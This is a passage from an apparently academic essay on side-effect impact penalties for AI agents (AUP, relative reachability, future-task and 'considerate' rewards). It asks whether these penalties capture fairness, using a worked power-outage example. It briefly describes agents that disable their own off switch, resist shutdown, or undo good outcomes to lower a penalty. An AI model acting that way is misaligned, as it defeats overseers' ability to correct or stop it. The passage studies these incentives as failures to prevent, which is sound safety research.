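The vase accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two moves. In this example, one auxiliary reward depends explicitly on the vase, but Turner and colleagues found that random auxiliary rewards often work too, apparently because breaking things makes many different goals harder to achieve.

AUP also penalises gains in ability, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its own off switch. An agent that does this can achieve more under almost any reward function than one that lets people turn it off.

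### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a reason for caring about reachability in the first place, which is that we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a bonus for being able to complete an unknown second task:

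$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \lambda \, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i) \, V_i^*(s_T), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ will be next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

On the six-square grid, with $\gamma$ very close to 1, the robot gets a bonus of $\lambda$ for finishing with the vase intact and $6\lambda/11$ for finishing with it broken. The detour is better if the difference, $5\lambda/11$, exceeds 2, so $\lambda$ must exceed 4.4. This is twice the earlier threshold because the robot now loses the $5\lambda/11$ once, at the end, whereas before it lost it on both moves.

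The bonus can encourage the agent to interfere with events it did not cause. If a person is eating lunch, future tasks that involve the lunch will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default policy, and count a future task only to the extent that both could complete it. When outcomes are certain, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so the future-task method is more a justification for that earlier penalty than a different one.

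### What the original experiments found

The first experiments used gridworlds only slightly larger than the one above. In one, the quickest path to the goal gets a box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Both paths make the starting state unreachable, so the simple measure $1 - R$ couldn't distinguish them and failed with every baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability and AUP's measure both made the agent take the longer path. Bad choices of baseline caused other failures, such as an agent taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

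Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, including one where the agent could bump into a person and one where it could disable its off switch. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed in two, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains as AUP does. The AUP agent never completed its task once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary total to zero, so finishing earned $1 - \lambda$.

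The exact future-task method, with a default policy, avoided all the side effects in the worlds where it was feasible to compute, but it ran out of memory in a larger puzzle with three boxes. In that puzzle, a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the future-task bonus. Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute in larger environments because it compares every pair of states.

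*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red cells. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's run with those that would have been there without the agent.

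Agents trained on the reward alone learned the tasks but did a lot of damage. Wainwright and Eckersley then tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its own starting state. In levels where nothing else moved, this gave a tolerable trade-off between completing the tasks and avoiding damage. In levels with random growth, it encouraged agents to destroy the new cells, and large penalties made agents do very little.

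Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled AUP up to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. It came from a small network that had learned, from random exploration, to compress what the agent saw into one number. The results varied a good deal by task:

| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with an agent without AUP | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
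| Building patterns, no random growth | 28% | Higher |
| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions in damage are real, and some come with no loss in task performance. But we can learn little about fairness from them. The green cells belong to nobody and the gridworlds contain at most one person, so harm could not fall on one person rather than another.

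### Penalties for language-model agents

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that most research on side effects in language-model agents tests for them without training agents to avoid them. But several recent papers use penalties.

*StateForge* (2026) trains agents that use software tools, and lowers their reward for unexpected changes to the environment, with larger penalties for bigger changes. It checks for these changes at the end of the task, so a change that the agent had already undone would presumably not be penalised. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises specific actions that a program can detect, such as destructive shell commands. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, with a similar (and low) success rate. Agents trained with the penalty but no task reward learned to do nothing.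 *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested a penalty for harming an absent team. The share of favours between agents that caused such harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, though the agents also helped each other less.

These penalties depend on a list of expected changes, a list of forbidden actions or a named victim. The method in Overman and Bayati (2026), *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, is closer to AUP. It penalises an action according to how far other models' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious default, and applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action, not during training. In a text-based game, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% at about the same reward. One of the scoring models was a "Fairness Monitor", but the rates cover violations of every kind, so they don't show how much its scores contributed.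 *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a formal design for agents that accept correction. The design includes a version of the AUP penalty calculated from the agent's beliefs about the state.

### The penalties on the outage example

In the outage example, suppose the state records how many heat waves have passed and which neighbourhoods have power. Power returns the same day, so after heat wave $t$ the state is always "$t$ heat waves have passed and both neighbourhoods have power", whether the operator has cut Riverside every time or alternated between the two neighbourhoods.

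For relative reachability, the deviation depends only on the current state and the baseline state. Both states are the same under the two policies, so the policies have the same total deviation over the summer, $K$. The cheapest policy earns $-10 - \lambda K$ and the even split earns $-15 - \lambda K$, so the cheapest policy is ahead by 5 for any value of $\lambda$. If the baseline is itself some pattern of cuts, $K$ is 0.

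AUP also penalizes both actions equally. Cutting Riverside and cutting Hilltop lead to the same next state, so $Q_i$ is the same for both actions under any auxiliary reward that depends on the state. The future-task bonus is also the same for both policies, because the operator starts its next task from the same final state with the same options.

Adding current outages or past cuts to the state would not make the penalty measure fairness. If the operator received a penalty of $c$ for each neighbourhood during an outage, the total penalty would be $10c$ under every policy, because the neighbourhoods are the same size and every policy makes ten cuts. If the state included a running tally of each neighbourhood's past cuts, the final states would differ, but an operator with a tally of ten and zero would have as many possible futures as one with a tally of five each. Comparing the tally with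 a baseline would give the policies different penalties, but these would measure distance from the baseline's tally, whether or not that tally was fair.

### Whose options the penalties protect

The cause is easiest to see in a formula that Krakovna and colleagues use to cover both relative reachability and AUP:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

In relative reachability, $x$ is a state and $V_x$ is the agent's best chance of reaching it, with more distant states counting for less. In AUP, $x$ is a reward function and $V_x$ is the most the agent could earn under it. The function $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses. In both cases, $V_x$ describes what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures that AUP and the future-task method protect as "the agent's own options".

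The standard penalties therefore count a Riverside family's tenth outage only if the family's experience changes what the operator can bring about later. The gap between the neighbourhoods is a side effect by the causal test, but these penalties don't measure it, because they cover less than the term "side effect" suggests.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to choose the weights $w_x$, since people care about some states much more than others. A designer could also let $V_x$ stand for a resident's prospects instead of the agent's, roughly as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do. With either change, the designer would have to decide which outcomes or people to count, and a general impact penalty was attractive because it avoided that decision.

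### When unfair harm does count

Impact penalties can still cover some harms to people. Turner and colleagues list harming workers and breaking expensive equipment as mistakes that damage the ability to pursue many goals. Outages can also do lasting damage. If an outage makes people ill and the state includes their illness, states in which those people are well become unreachable, and the penalty applies.

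To see how far this goes, suppose the state records whether the residents of each neighbourhood are well or permanently ill. That makes four possible states of health. If both neighbourhoods are well, all four are reachable, because further heat waves may come. If Riverside is ill, only two are, so $d_{RR} = 1/2$. If both are ill, only one is, and $d_{RR} = 3/4$. Let the operator pay the penalty once, at the end of the summer, with $\lambda = 12$ and a baseline in which everyone is well. The best policy then depends on how many outages it takes to make a neighbourhood ill:

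| Outages that cause lasting illness | Total cost of ten cuts to Riverside | Total cost of the even split | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 16 | 24 | Riverside 10, Hilltop 0 (cost 16) |
| 6 or more | 16 | 15 | Riverside 5, Hilltop 5 (cost 15) |
| 8 or more | 16 | 15 | Riverside 7, Hilltop 3 (cost 13) |

The even split is best only when illness starts at the sixth outage, and only because no other split keeps everyone well. If people can stand seven outages, the penalty prevents illness but still leaves Riverside with 70% of the outages. If three outages are enough to cause illness, the penalty makes the even split look worse than before, since sharing the outages would make people in both neighbourhoods ill. That result is defensible because fewer people fall ill, but Riverside bears all of the harm. In each row, the penalty limits the total amount of lasting damage, and the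 split becomes fairer only when limiting that damage requires it.

So an impact penalty can help with unfair harms that last, are represented in the agent's model and make some states unreachable. Death and chronic illness are the clearest examples, and losing a home or a business could be another. The penalty does nothing about hot afternoons, lost sleep or the resentment of always being the neighbourhood that loses power, unless these have lasting effects.

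Lost income is harder to classify because reachability depends on the best policy available to the agent, whether or not the agent follows it. If the operator could compensate Riverside's residents for their lost wages, then with $\gamma_r = 1$ the loss counts as reversible and incurs no penalty, even if the operator never pays them.

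## What counts as no impact

In the illness example, the penalty measured how far the operator had moved the world from a baseline in which everyone was well, and hardly anyone would object to that baseline. Choosing a baseline for the outages is harder, because somebody has to lose power in every heat wave. The operator could compare its policy with a summer without outages, with the way it has shared them out in the past, or with an even split, and this choice determines which policy gets the lowest penalty.

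### Three kinds of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of the baseline $s'_t$:

- The starting-state baseline, $s_0$, is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at step $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to step $t-1$ and then done nothing for one step.

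"Doing nothing" means taking an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

The starting-state baseline works well if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make, and it can lower its penalty by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and it led the agent in one of their gridworlds to take the customer's sushi. An agent with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone, so a penalty with the starting-state baseline was worse than none. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

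### Offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, even good ones, to return to the baseline. In another of the gridworlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for the rest of the episode. Agents trained with relative reachability and $\gamma_r = 0.99$ took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back on. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and no penalty for gains, the agents left the vase where it was safe. They could always have put it back, so taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty.

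Offsetting could also undo a fairer outcome. Suppose the power operator earns a reward for repairing a faulty line to Riverside. The line would have stayed faulty if the operator had done nothing, so a penalty that counts gains as well as losses applies every day the line works. Once the operator has collected the reward, it has a reason to break the line again to avoid further penalties.

The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalising each change once, when the agent makes it, so undoing the change later does not reduce the penalty. Delayed effects need an extra calculation. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, then by the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too, so the breakage adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts at each step, one from the current state and one from the baseline, and assume in both that the agent does nothing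 from then on.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that the stepwise baseline removes good offsetting along with bad. In their example, taken from Krakovna's later work on future tasks, an agent goes out shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the front door open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty.

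Under their rule, an agent may undo whatever it did as a means to the task, such as opening the door, but should leave the consequences of completing the task alone. None of the three baselines makes that distinction. The future-task paper suggested allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore side effects in those states, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer to use a causal graph to find everything that follows from reaching the goal, and stop the agent from interfering with that. This requires a goal state, which the outage operator doesn't have because its costs arrive with each heat wave. Lindner and colleagues leave such tasks as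 an open problem.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both inaction baselines rest on the assumption that an idle agent is harmless. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but an agent that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash it. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, the baseline at every moment is a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

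Chaotic environments are also a problem, because almost anything the agent does, even moving around, eventually makes the world very different from how it would otherwise have been. Lindner and colleagues explain that a high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one allows serious damage.

The power operator is more like the driver than the cleaning robot. It cuts off one neighbourhood to stop the grid from collapsing, so if it did nothing, both neighbourhoods might lose power in every heat wave. Compared with that outcome, every other policy would look good.

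Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy to replace inaction, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead defined inaction as never having deployed the agent. Without the agent, people would presumably go on running the grid as before, so both suggestions could easily make past practice the baseline.

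### The baselines on the outage example

Suppose the state includes a tally of each neighbourhood's cuts over the summer, and the operator pays the penalty once, at the end. Write each policy as its cuts to (Riverside, Hilltop), so the cheapest policy is (10, 0), past practice is (8, 2) and the even split is (5, 5). For a policy $(x_R, x_H)$ and a baseline $(b_R, b_H)$, a simple deviation measure is

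$$d = |x_R - b_R| + |x_H - b_H|$$

A variant counts only the outages that a policy adds for each neighbourhood, much as relative reachability counts only losses. The two measures give these penalties, before multiplying by $\lambda$:

| Baseline | All changes: (10, 0) | All changes: (5, 5) | Added outages: (10, 0) | Added outages: (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past practice (8, 2) | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
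| No outages (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both lose power (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the baseline is past practice, the cheapest policy, which is unfair, gets a smaller penalty than the even split on both measures. It gives Riverside two more outages than before, while the even split gives Hilltop three more.

To see what the operator would do, let $k$ be the number of cuts to Hilltop. If the penalty counts all changes, the total cost is

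$$10 + k + 2\lambda\,|k - 2|$$

The cheapest policy is still best when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and keeping to past practice is best when it is above 0.5. No value of $\lambda$ makes the even split best. The penalty can therefore stop the gap in outage rates from growing from 60 to 100 percentage points, which helps Riverside, but it also discourages the operator from narrowing the gap.

If the baseline is no outages, every policy gets the same penalty, so the operator chooses the cheapest. The stepwise baseline has the same effect, since each cut adds one outage no matter who loses power. The policies also tie if doing nothing would cut off both neighbourhoods.

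With equal shares as the baseline, the total cost is $10 + k + 2\lambda\,|k - 5|$, and the even split is best whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. The deviation measure and the threshold are the same as before, but the recommendation is now fair. The penalty measures deviation from the baseline, not unfairness, so the designer had to decide that equal shares were fair before choosing that baseline.

A different deviation measure could break the ties. If the designer squares the differences, the cheapest policy scores 100 and the even split 50 against a baseline of no outages. The fairness judgement then comes from the squaring, which gives concentrated outages more weight. Squaring doesn't help when the baseline is past practice, where the cheapest policy scores 8 and the even split 18.

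### Neutral baselines in constitutional law

American lawyers have had a similar argument about which distributions count as neutral. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it rejected other laws meant to protect workers. Critics often accused the justices of activism. Cass Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) argued that the justices treated the market order under the common law as part of nature, when it was really a product of legal rules, and used it as the baseline for judging state action. Laws that redistributed wealth therefore looked to them like departures from neutrality. Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003) summarises this argument and then attacks it.

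Bernstein says the history is wrong. He denies that the Court saw the common law as natural, that it was trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and that it abandoned *Lochner* because it had come to reject government inaction as a baseline. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) concedes that his article "was not a work of legal history" but calls Bernstein's account incomplete.

The point about baselines doesn't depend on what the justices believed. An impact penalty measured from past practice counts eight outages a summer in Riverside as no impact and three extra outages in Hilltop as an impact that the operator must justify, even though somebody also chose the old pattern of cuts.

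### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Fairness metrics can also have a built-in baseline. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias preservation in machine learning*, call a metric bias preserving if a model that perfectly reproduces its target labels will always satisfy it, and bias transforming otherwise. Of 20 metrics listed in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving, including equality of opportunity. They classify demographic parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness as bias transforming.

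Suppose a model learns to imitate the operator's past decisions, and count keeping the power on as the favourable decision. In the records, Riverside keeps its power in two heat waves out of ten and Hilltop in eight. If the model copies the records exactly, then for both neighbourhoods

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G, Y=1) = 1$$

and it satisfies equality of opportunity. It fails demographic parity, at 20% against 80%. A model with no errors is also a model with zero deviation from past practice, so the metric accepts the old pattern for the same reason that the impact penalty did.

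Labels can record outcomes instead of past decisions, such as who repaid a loan. A model that predicted repayment perfectly wouldn't copy an earlier lender's prejudice, but it would still reflect whatever had left some groups less able to repay. Wachter and colleagues want developers to decide whether they accept the biases in their labels before using a bias-preserving metric. They don't recommend simply switching to the other kind of metric. They warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity could mean lending to people who can't repay, and that the resulting bankruptcies could make inequality worse.

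Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which takes account of historical disadvantage, and not just at treating everyone the same from now on. If there is already a significant and unjustified disparity, using a bias-preserving metric could give claimants evidence of discrimination, and the organisation would then have to justify the disparity. The outage operator might find this difficult, because British guidance that the paper cites says that reducing costs is not a legitimate aim if the only reason is that discriminating is cheaper.

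### Harm relative to a default

A negative side effect is a harm, and recent attempts to define harm formally also need something to compare the outcome with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility $d$. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them with utility below $d$ and causes a worse outcome for them than an alternative action could have.

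In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so the default is not having them and he suffers no harm. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season for years, the default would plausibly include the clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but probably not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They see the room for disagreement as an advantage, because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about.

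In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they turn this into an amount. If an action leads to outcome $o$ and an alternative would have led to $o'$, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

where $u$ is the person's utility and $o'$ is the alternative outcome that makes the harm largest.

To apply this to the outages, let a neighbourhood's utility be the number of heat waves in which it keeps its power. If past practice sets the defaults, they are 2 for Riverside and 8 for Hilltop. The cheapest policy leaves Riverside with 0, a harm of 2. The even split leaves Hilltop with 5, a harm of 3. These harms match the table's columns for added outages, and the results for the other baselines match too. The problem of choosing a baseline therefore remains. If expectations determine the default, the same treatment counts as less harm to people who are used to being treated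 badly. Eight outages would count as no harm to Riverside but as 6 units of harm to Hilltop.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead compares outcomes with those of a default action. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but doctors prefer the first. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms the 10% of patients who die from it but would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues agree that the first treatment does less harm, but they reject using no treatment as the default. They compare all three options at once, which gives a harm of 16% for the first treatment and 20% for the second.

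Each side has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that, with a default action, a person who takes that action never counts as doing harm, even a doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a severe allergic reaction. If past practice is the default action, the operator could go on cutting Riverside eight times a summer without that counting as harm. Richens and colleagues note that, with a default utility, a person who stays at or above the default never counts as harmed, even if somebody has robbed them.

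### The case for the status quo

One reason to start from existing arrangements is that people have made plans around them. Some households in Hilltop may have gone without a battery because they expected two outages a summer, and they would be unprepared for five. That is a good reason to warn them and perhaps to phase in the change, but a weaker reason to leave Riverside with eight outages forever, since anyone in Hilltop can buy a battery given a few years' notice.

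A designer might try to allow for this by updating the baseline each year to the previous summer's pattern. The penalty for a change would then apply once instead of every summer. But this makes it easier to move in either direction. With $\lambda = 1$, switching from past practice to the cheapest policy would incur a single penalty of 4 and save 2 every summer, so the total savings would exceed the penalty by the third summer. With the baseline fixed at past practice, the penalty of 4 would recur every summer and the operator would never switch.

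Existing arrangements can also reflect what people want, which was the reason Amodei and colleagues gave for expecting side effects to be bad on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a similar idea precise. Write $H^{\emptyset}$ for the course of events if nobody deploys the agent, and $r^*_\gamma$ for total discounted reward under the designer's true preferences. Their baseline value is what the designer can expect in that case:

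$$V^{\emptyset} = \mathbb{E}[r^*_\gamma(H^{\emptyset})]$$

An agent that achieves less than the baseline value has made things worse. The baseline should be fairly good, because people have improved the world in the past and will go on improving it. In the gridworld example, its value is about 7.8, compared with 0 for a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from continued human activity.

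Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline could be bad if people had started in a bad situation and kept making it worse, but they call such examples contrived. That seems right when there is only one set of preferences to satisfy, as in their model. When people's interests conflict, though, the same arrangement can suit one group but not another, even in ordinary cases such as a neglected power line.

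They also use their baseline to compare how good outcomes are, whereas an impact penalty uses its baseline to measure how far apart outcomes are. Suppose again that the true benefit falls by 1 for each percentage point of difference between the neighbourhoods. Past practice then scores $-60$, so the even split is 60 better than the baseline and the cheapest policy is 40 worse. The impact penalty favoured the cheapest policy with the same baseline. Past practice is therefore a good reference point for someone who can already say which changes are improvements, but impact penalties are meant for designers who can't.

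The best argument for the status quo is that it guards against confident mistakes. Turner and colleagues, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, suggest that $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. A designer who is sure that an even split is fair may not know that Hilltop has a hospital, or that many of its residents depend on medical equipment. Past operators may have known, and the old pattern of cuts may reflect it. A penalty for departing from that pattern discourages the agent from acting on the designer's mistake.

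This argument is strong when a change would be hard to reverse and nobody can easily find out why things are as they are. It is stronger if the people burdened by the arrangement had some say in it. The outages don't fit that description very well. Each one lasts less than a day, and the operator can check for a hospital before acting and change the pattern again next summer. If the operator finds that Riverside is cheaper to cut only because the company neglected its lines for decades, the old pattern is no longer evidence of what is fair, though Hilltop should still get some warning.

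## Whose losses count, and how they are added up

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, they can measure how much each person has lost. To combine those losses into a single penalty, they must also decide how one person's loss compares with another's. Research on side effects usually treats losses as absolute, so a broken vase or a lost night's sleep counts for the same amount whatever happens to anyone else. Fairness, however, depends on how people fare relative to each other. Ten outages are equally unpleasant for Riverside whether Hilltop has ten or none, but Riverside can complain of unfair treatment only if Hilltop has none.

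In their work on quantifying harm, Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that would each harm 1,000 residents of a city of 100,000 by the same amount. Under one policy the victims are more or less a random sample, and under the other they all belong to one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. Most of us would feel quite differently about the second policy, but a penalty on total harm would be the same for both.

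### The rewards in *Be Considerate*

*Be Considerate*, which has a 2021 version and a 2022 conference version, is the main attempt to connect the two ideas. In the conference version, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of others. Their approach protects other people's options, whereas the earlier impact penalties protect the agent's own.

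The agent first acts alone until its task ends in some state $s'$. Other people then act, following fixed policies that the agent can't control. The agent may not know what is good for them, so it works with a set of possible value functions. $V(s')$ is what somebody can expect to get if the agent leaves the world in state $s'$, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right function. The agent receives its task reward multiplied by $\alpha_1$ at every step, plus a bonus at the end. Leaving out the discount factor, the possible bonuses are:

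| Version | Bonus for ending in $s'$ |
|---|---|
| Expected value to others | $\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\alpha_2 \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$ |
| Losses only | $\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, \min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ |
| Worst-off stakeholder | $\min_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$ |

In the last row, $V^{(i)}_j$ is the $j$th value function that stakeholder $i$ might have, and $P(V_{ij})$ is its probability.

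The numbers $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and so on are called caring coefficients. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$, it ignores its own reward. A designer can also give each stakeholder a separate coefficient and add up the results.

The expected-value bonus lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. The losses-only bonus prevents this by counting each person's value only up to its level in the starting state $s_0$. It still adds the losses together, and it has the problems of the starting-state baseline.

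In the worst-case version, if the agent doesn't know whether Riverside's residents depend on medical equipment, it assumes whichever possibility makes the outcome worst. The worst-off version averages over that uncertainty for each stakeholder and then uses the lowest average. The two versions give the same result if every value function belongs to a different person, the agent is certain about all of them, and the coefficients are equal.

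The coefficients in the worst-off formula work as intended only when values are negative, as they are when each step subtracts a point. Suppose instead that Riverside can expect 4 and Hilltop 6. With equal coefficients, Riverside is worst off and the agent tries to help it. If the designer doubles Riverside's coefficient to give it more priority, its weighted value rises to 8, and the agent helps Hilltop instead.

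An agent that expects a bad bonus also has a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen with the expected-value bonus if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and some policy is certain to finish.

### What the considerate agents did

The 2022 version compares the expected-value bonus with two alternatives in a simulated kitchen. One alternative has no bonus. The other, modelled on the future-task method, asks how well the acting agent itself could carry out the next person's task. The table gives the effect on the next person, compared with starting from an untouched kitchen:

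| Scenario | No bonus | Agent's own abilities | Next person's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Can't finish | No extra steps | No extra steps |
| Peanut | Can't finish | Can't finish | No extra steps |
| Salt | Can't finish | 1 extra step | No extra steps |
| Cookies | No extra steps | Saves 2 steps | Saves 2 steps |

In the peanut scenario, the next person has an allergy. An agent that imagines itself doing the task only cleans the kitchen, while the considerate agent also disinfects it, which takes an extra step. In the salt scenario, the acting agent is tall and may put the salt on a shelf that the next person takes longer to reach. Both scenarios show that it matters whose abilities the agent considers, but they can't test fairness between stakeholders because only one person comes next.

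The 2021 version also tests two agents acting at the same time in Craft World, a grid where each has to collect wood and a hammer, make a box in a locked factory and leave. There is only one key. The second agent follows a fixed policy and loses 100 points if it can't finish. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three outcomes:

| $\alpha_2$ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total | What the acting agent does |
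|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the second agent use the key first |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worth doing once $\alpha_2$ exceeds $1/90$, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worth doing once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1.

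A tiny amount of care therefore prevents most of the harm, which is probably the best evidence for this approach. Raising the coefficient further only changes who has to wait. Both outcomes total −58 and give the worse-off agent −33, so no rule that treats the two agents alike can rank one above the other.

In a version where the agents take turns, a very high coefficient reduced the average reward because the first agent carried extra wood for the second, which could have fetched it with no more effort.

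In a smaller illustration, three agents are heading for an exit and lose a point per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1. If its coefficient for the gardener is 0, it walks through the garden, and if it is 1, it goes around. At 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, because keeping the third agent out of the garden is worth $10 \times 20 = 200$ points to it. The third agent then has to take the longer path, so it loses extra points because of the acting agent's concern for the gardener.

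The second illustration has six agents who each want to play with a doll, entering and leaving at different places. The acting agent plays first and decides where to leave it:

- With the expected-value bonus, it leaves the doll close to most of the others.
- With the worst-case bonus, it makes the distance to the furthest agent as short as possible.
- With the losses-only bonus, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.
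- With a bonus for its own future ability, it leaves the doll by its own door.
- With no bonus, it takes the doll away.

Each value function here belongs to a different agent, so the worst-case bonus protects the worst-off agent. The experiments come no closer than this to testing fairness. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write that their method could be used with mathematical fairness criteria, "though we do not explore this in great measure here". They give a formula for the worst-off reward but do not test it in an experiment.

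### Learning by swapping places

An earlier method avoids asking for other people's value functions. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, had an agent imagine trading places with somebody else and judge the result by its own standards. Q-learning is a way of learning how much total reward each action leads to. The empathic version chooses actions by a weighted average,

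$$\beta \times \text{own value} + (1-\beta) \times \text{value after swapping places}$$

where $\beta$ measures selfishness.

In one experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. Selfish robots harmed the cat more often, and this helped them survive because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but they eventually managed to survive without harming the cat.

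In the other, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the combined total, which gives 1 for equal shares and 0 if one side gets everything. Equality was highest at $\beta = 0.5$, when the robot gave equal weight to both.

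Sharing the batteries increased their total value because each extra battery was worth less than the one before. If the robot took all nine, they would be worth 5.4 points, but a split of five and four would be worth $4.0 + 3.4 = 7.4$. If each battery had added the same value, every split would have had the same total, so the robot had no preference for equality as such.

Swapping places with another party works only if that party wants roughly what the agent wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into the wall, while a cat would not. They considered only one other party at a time, but suggest that with several, the agent could use the average of the parties' estimated values, which would be utilitarian, or the minimum, which would put more emphasis on suffering.

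### Adding up the outages

The outage example shows how much this choice matters. If the baseline is a summer without outages, each neighbourhood's loss is its number of cuts. As before, (10, 0) is the cheapest policy and (5, 5) is the even split.

| Way of adding up losses | (10, 0) | Past practice (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Largest loss | 10 | 8 | 5 |
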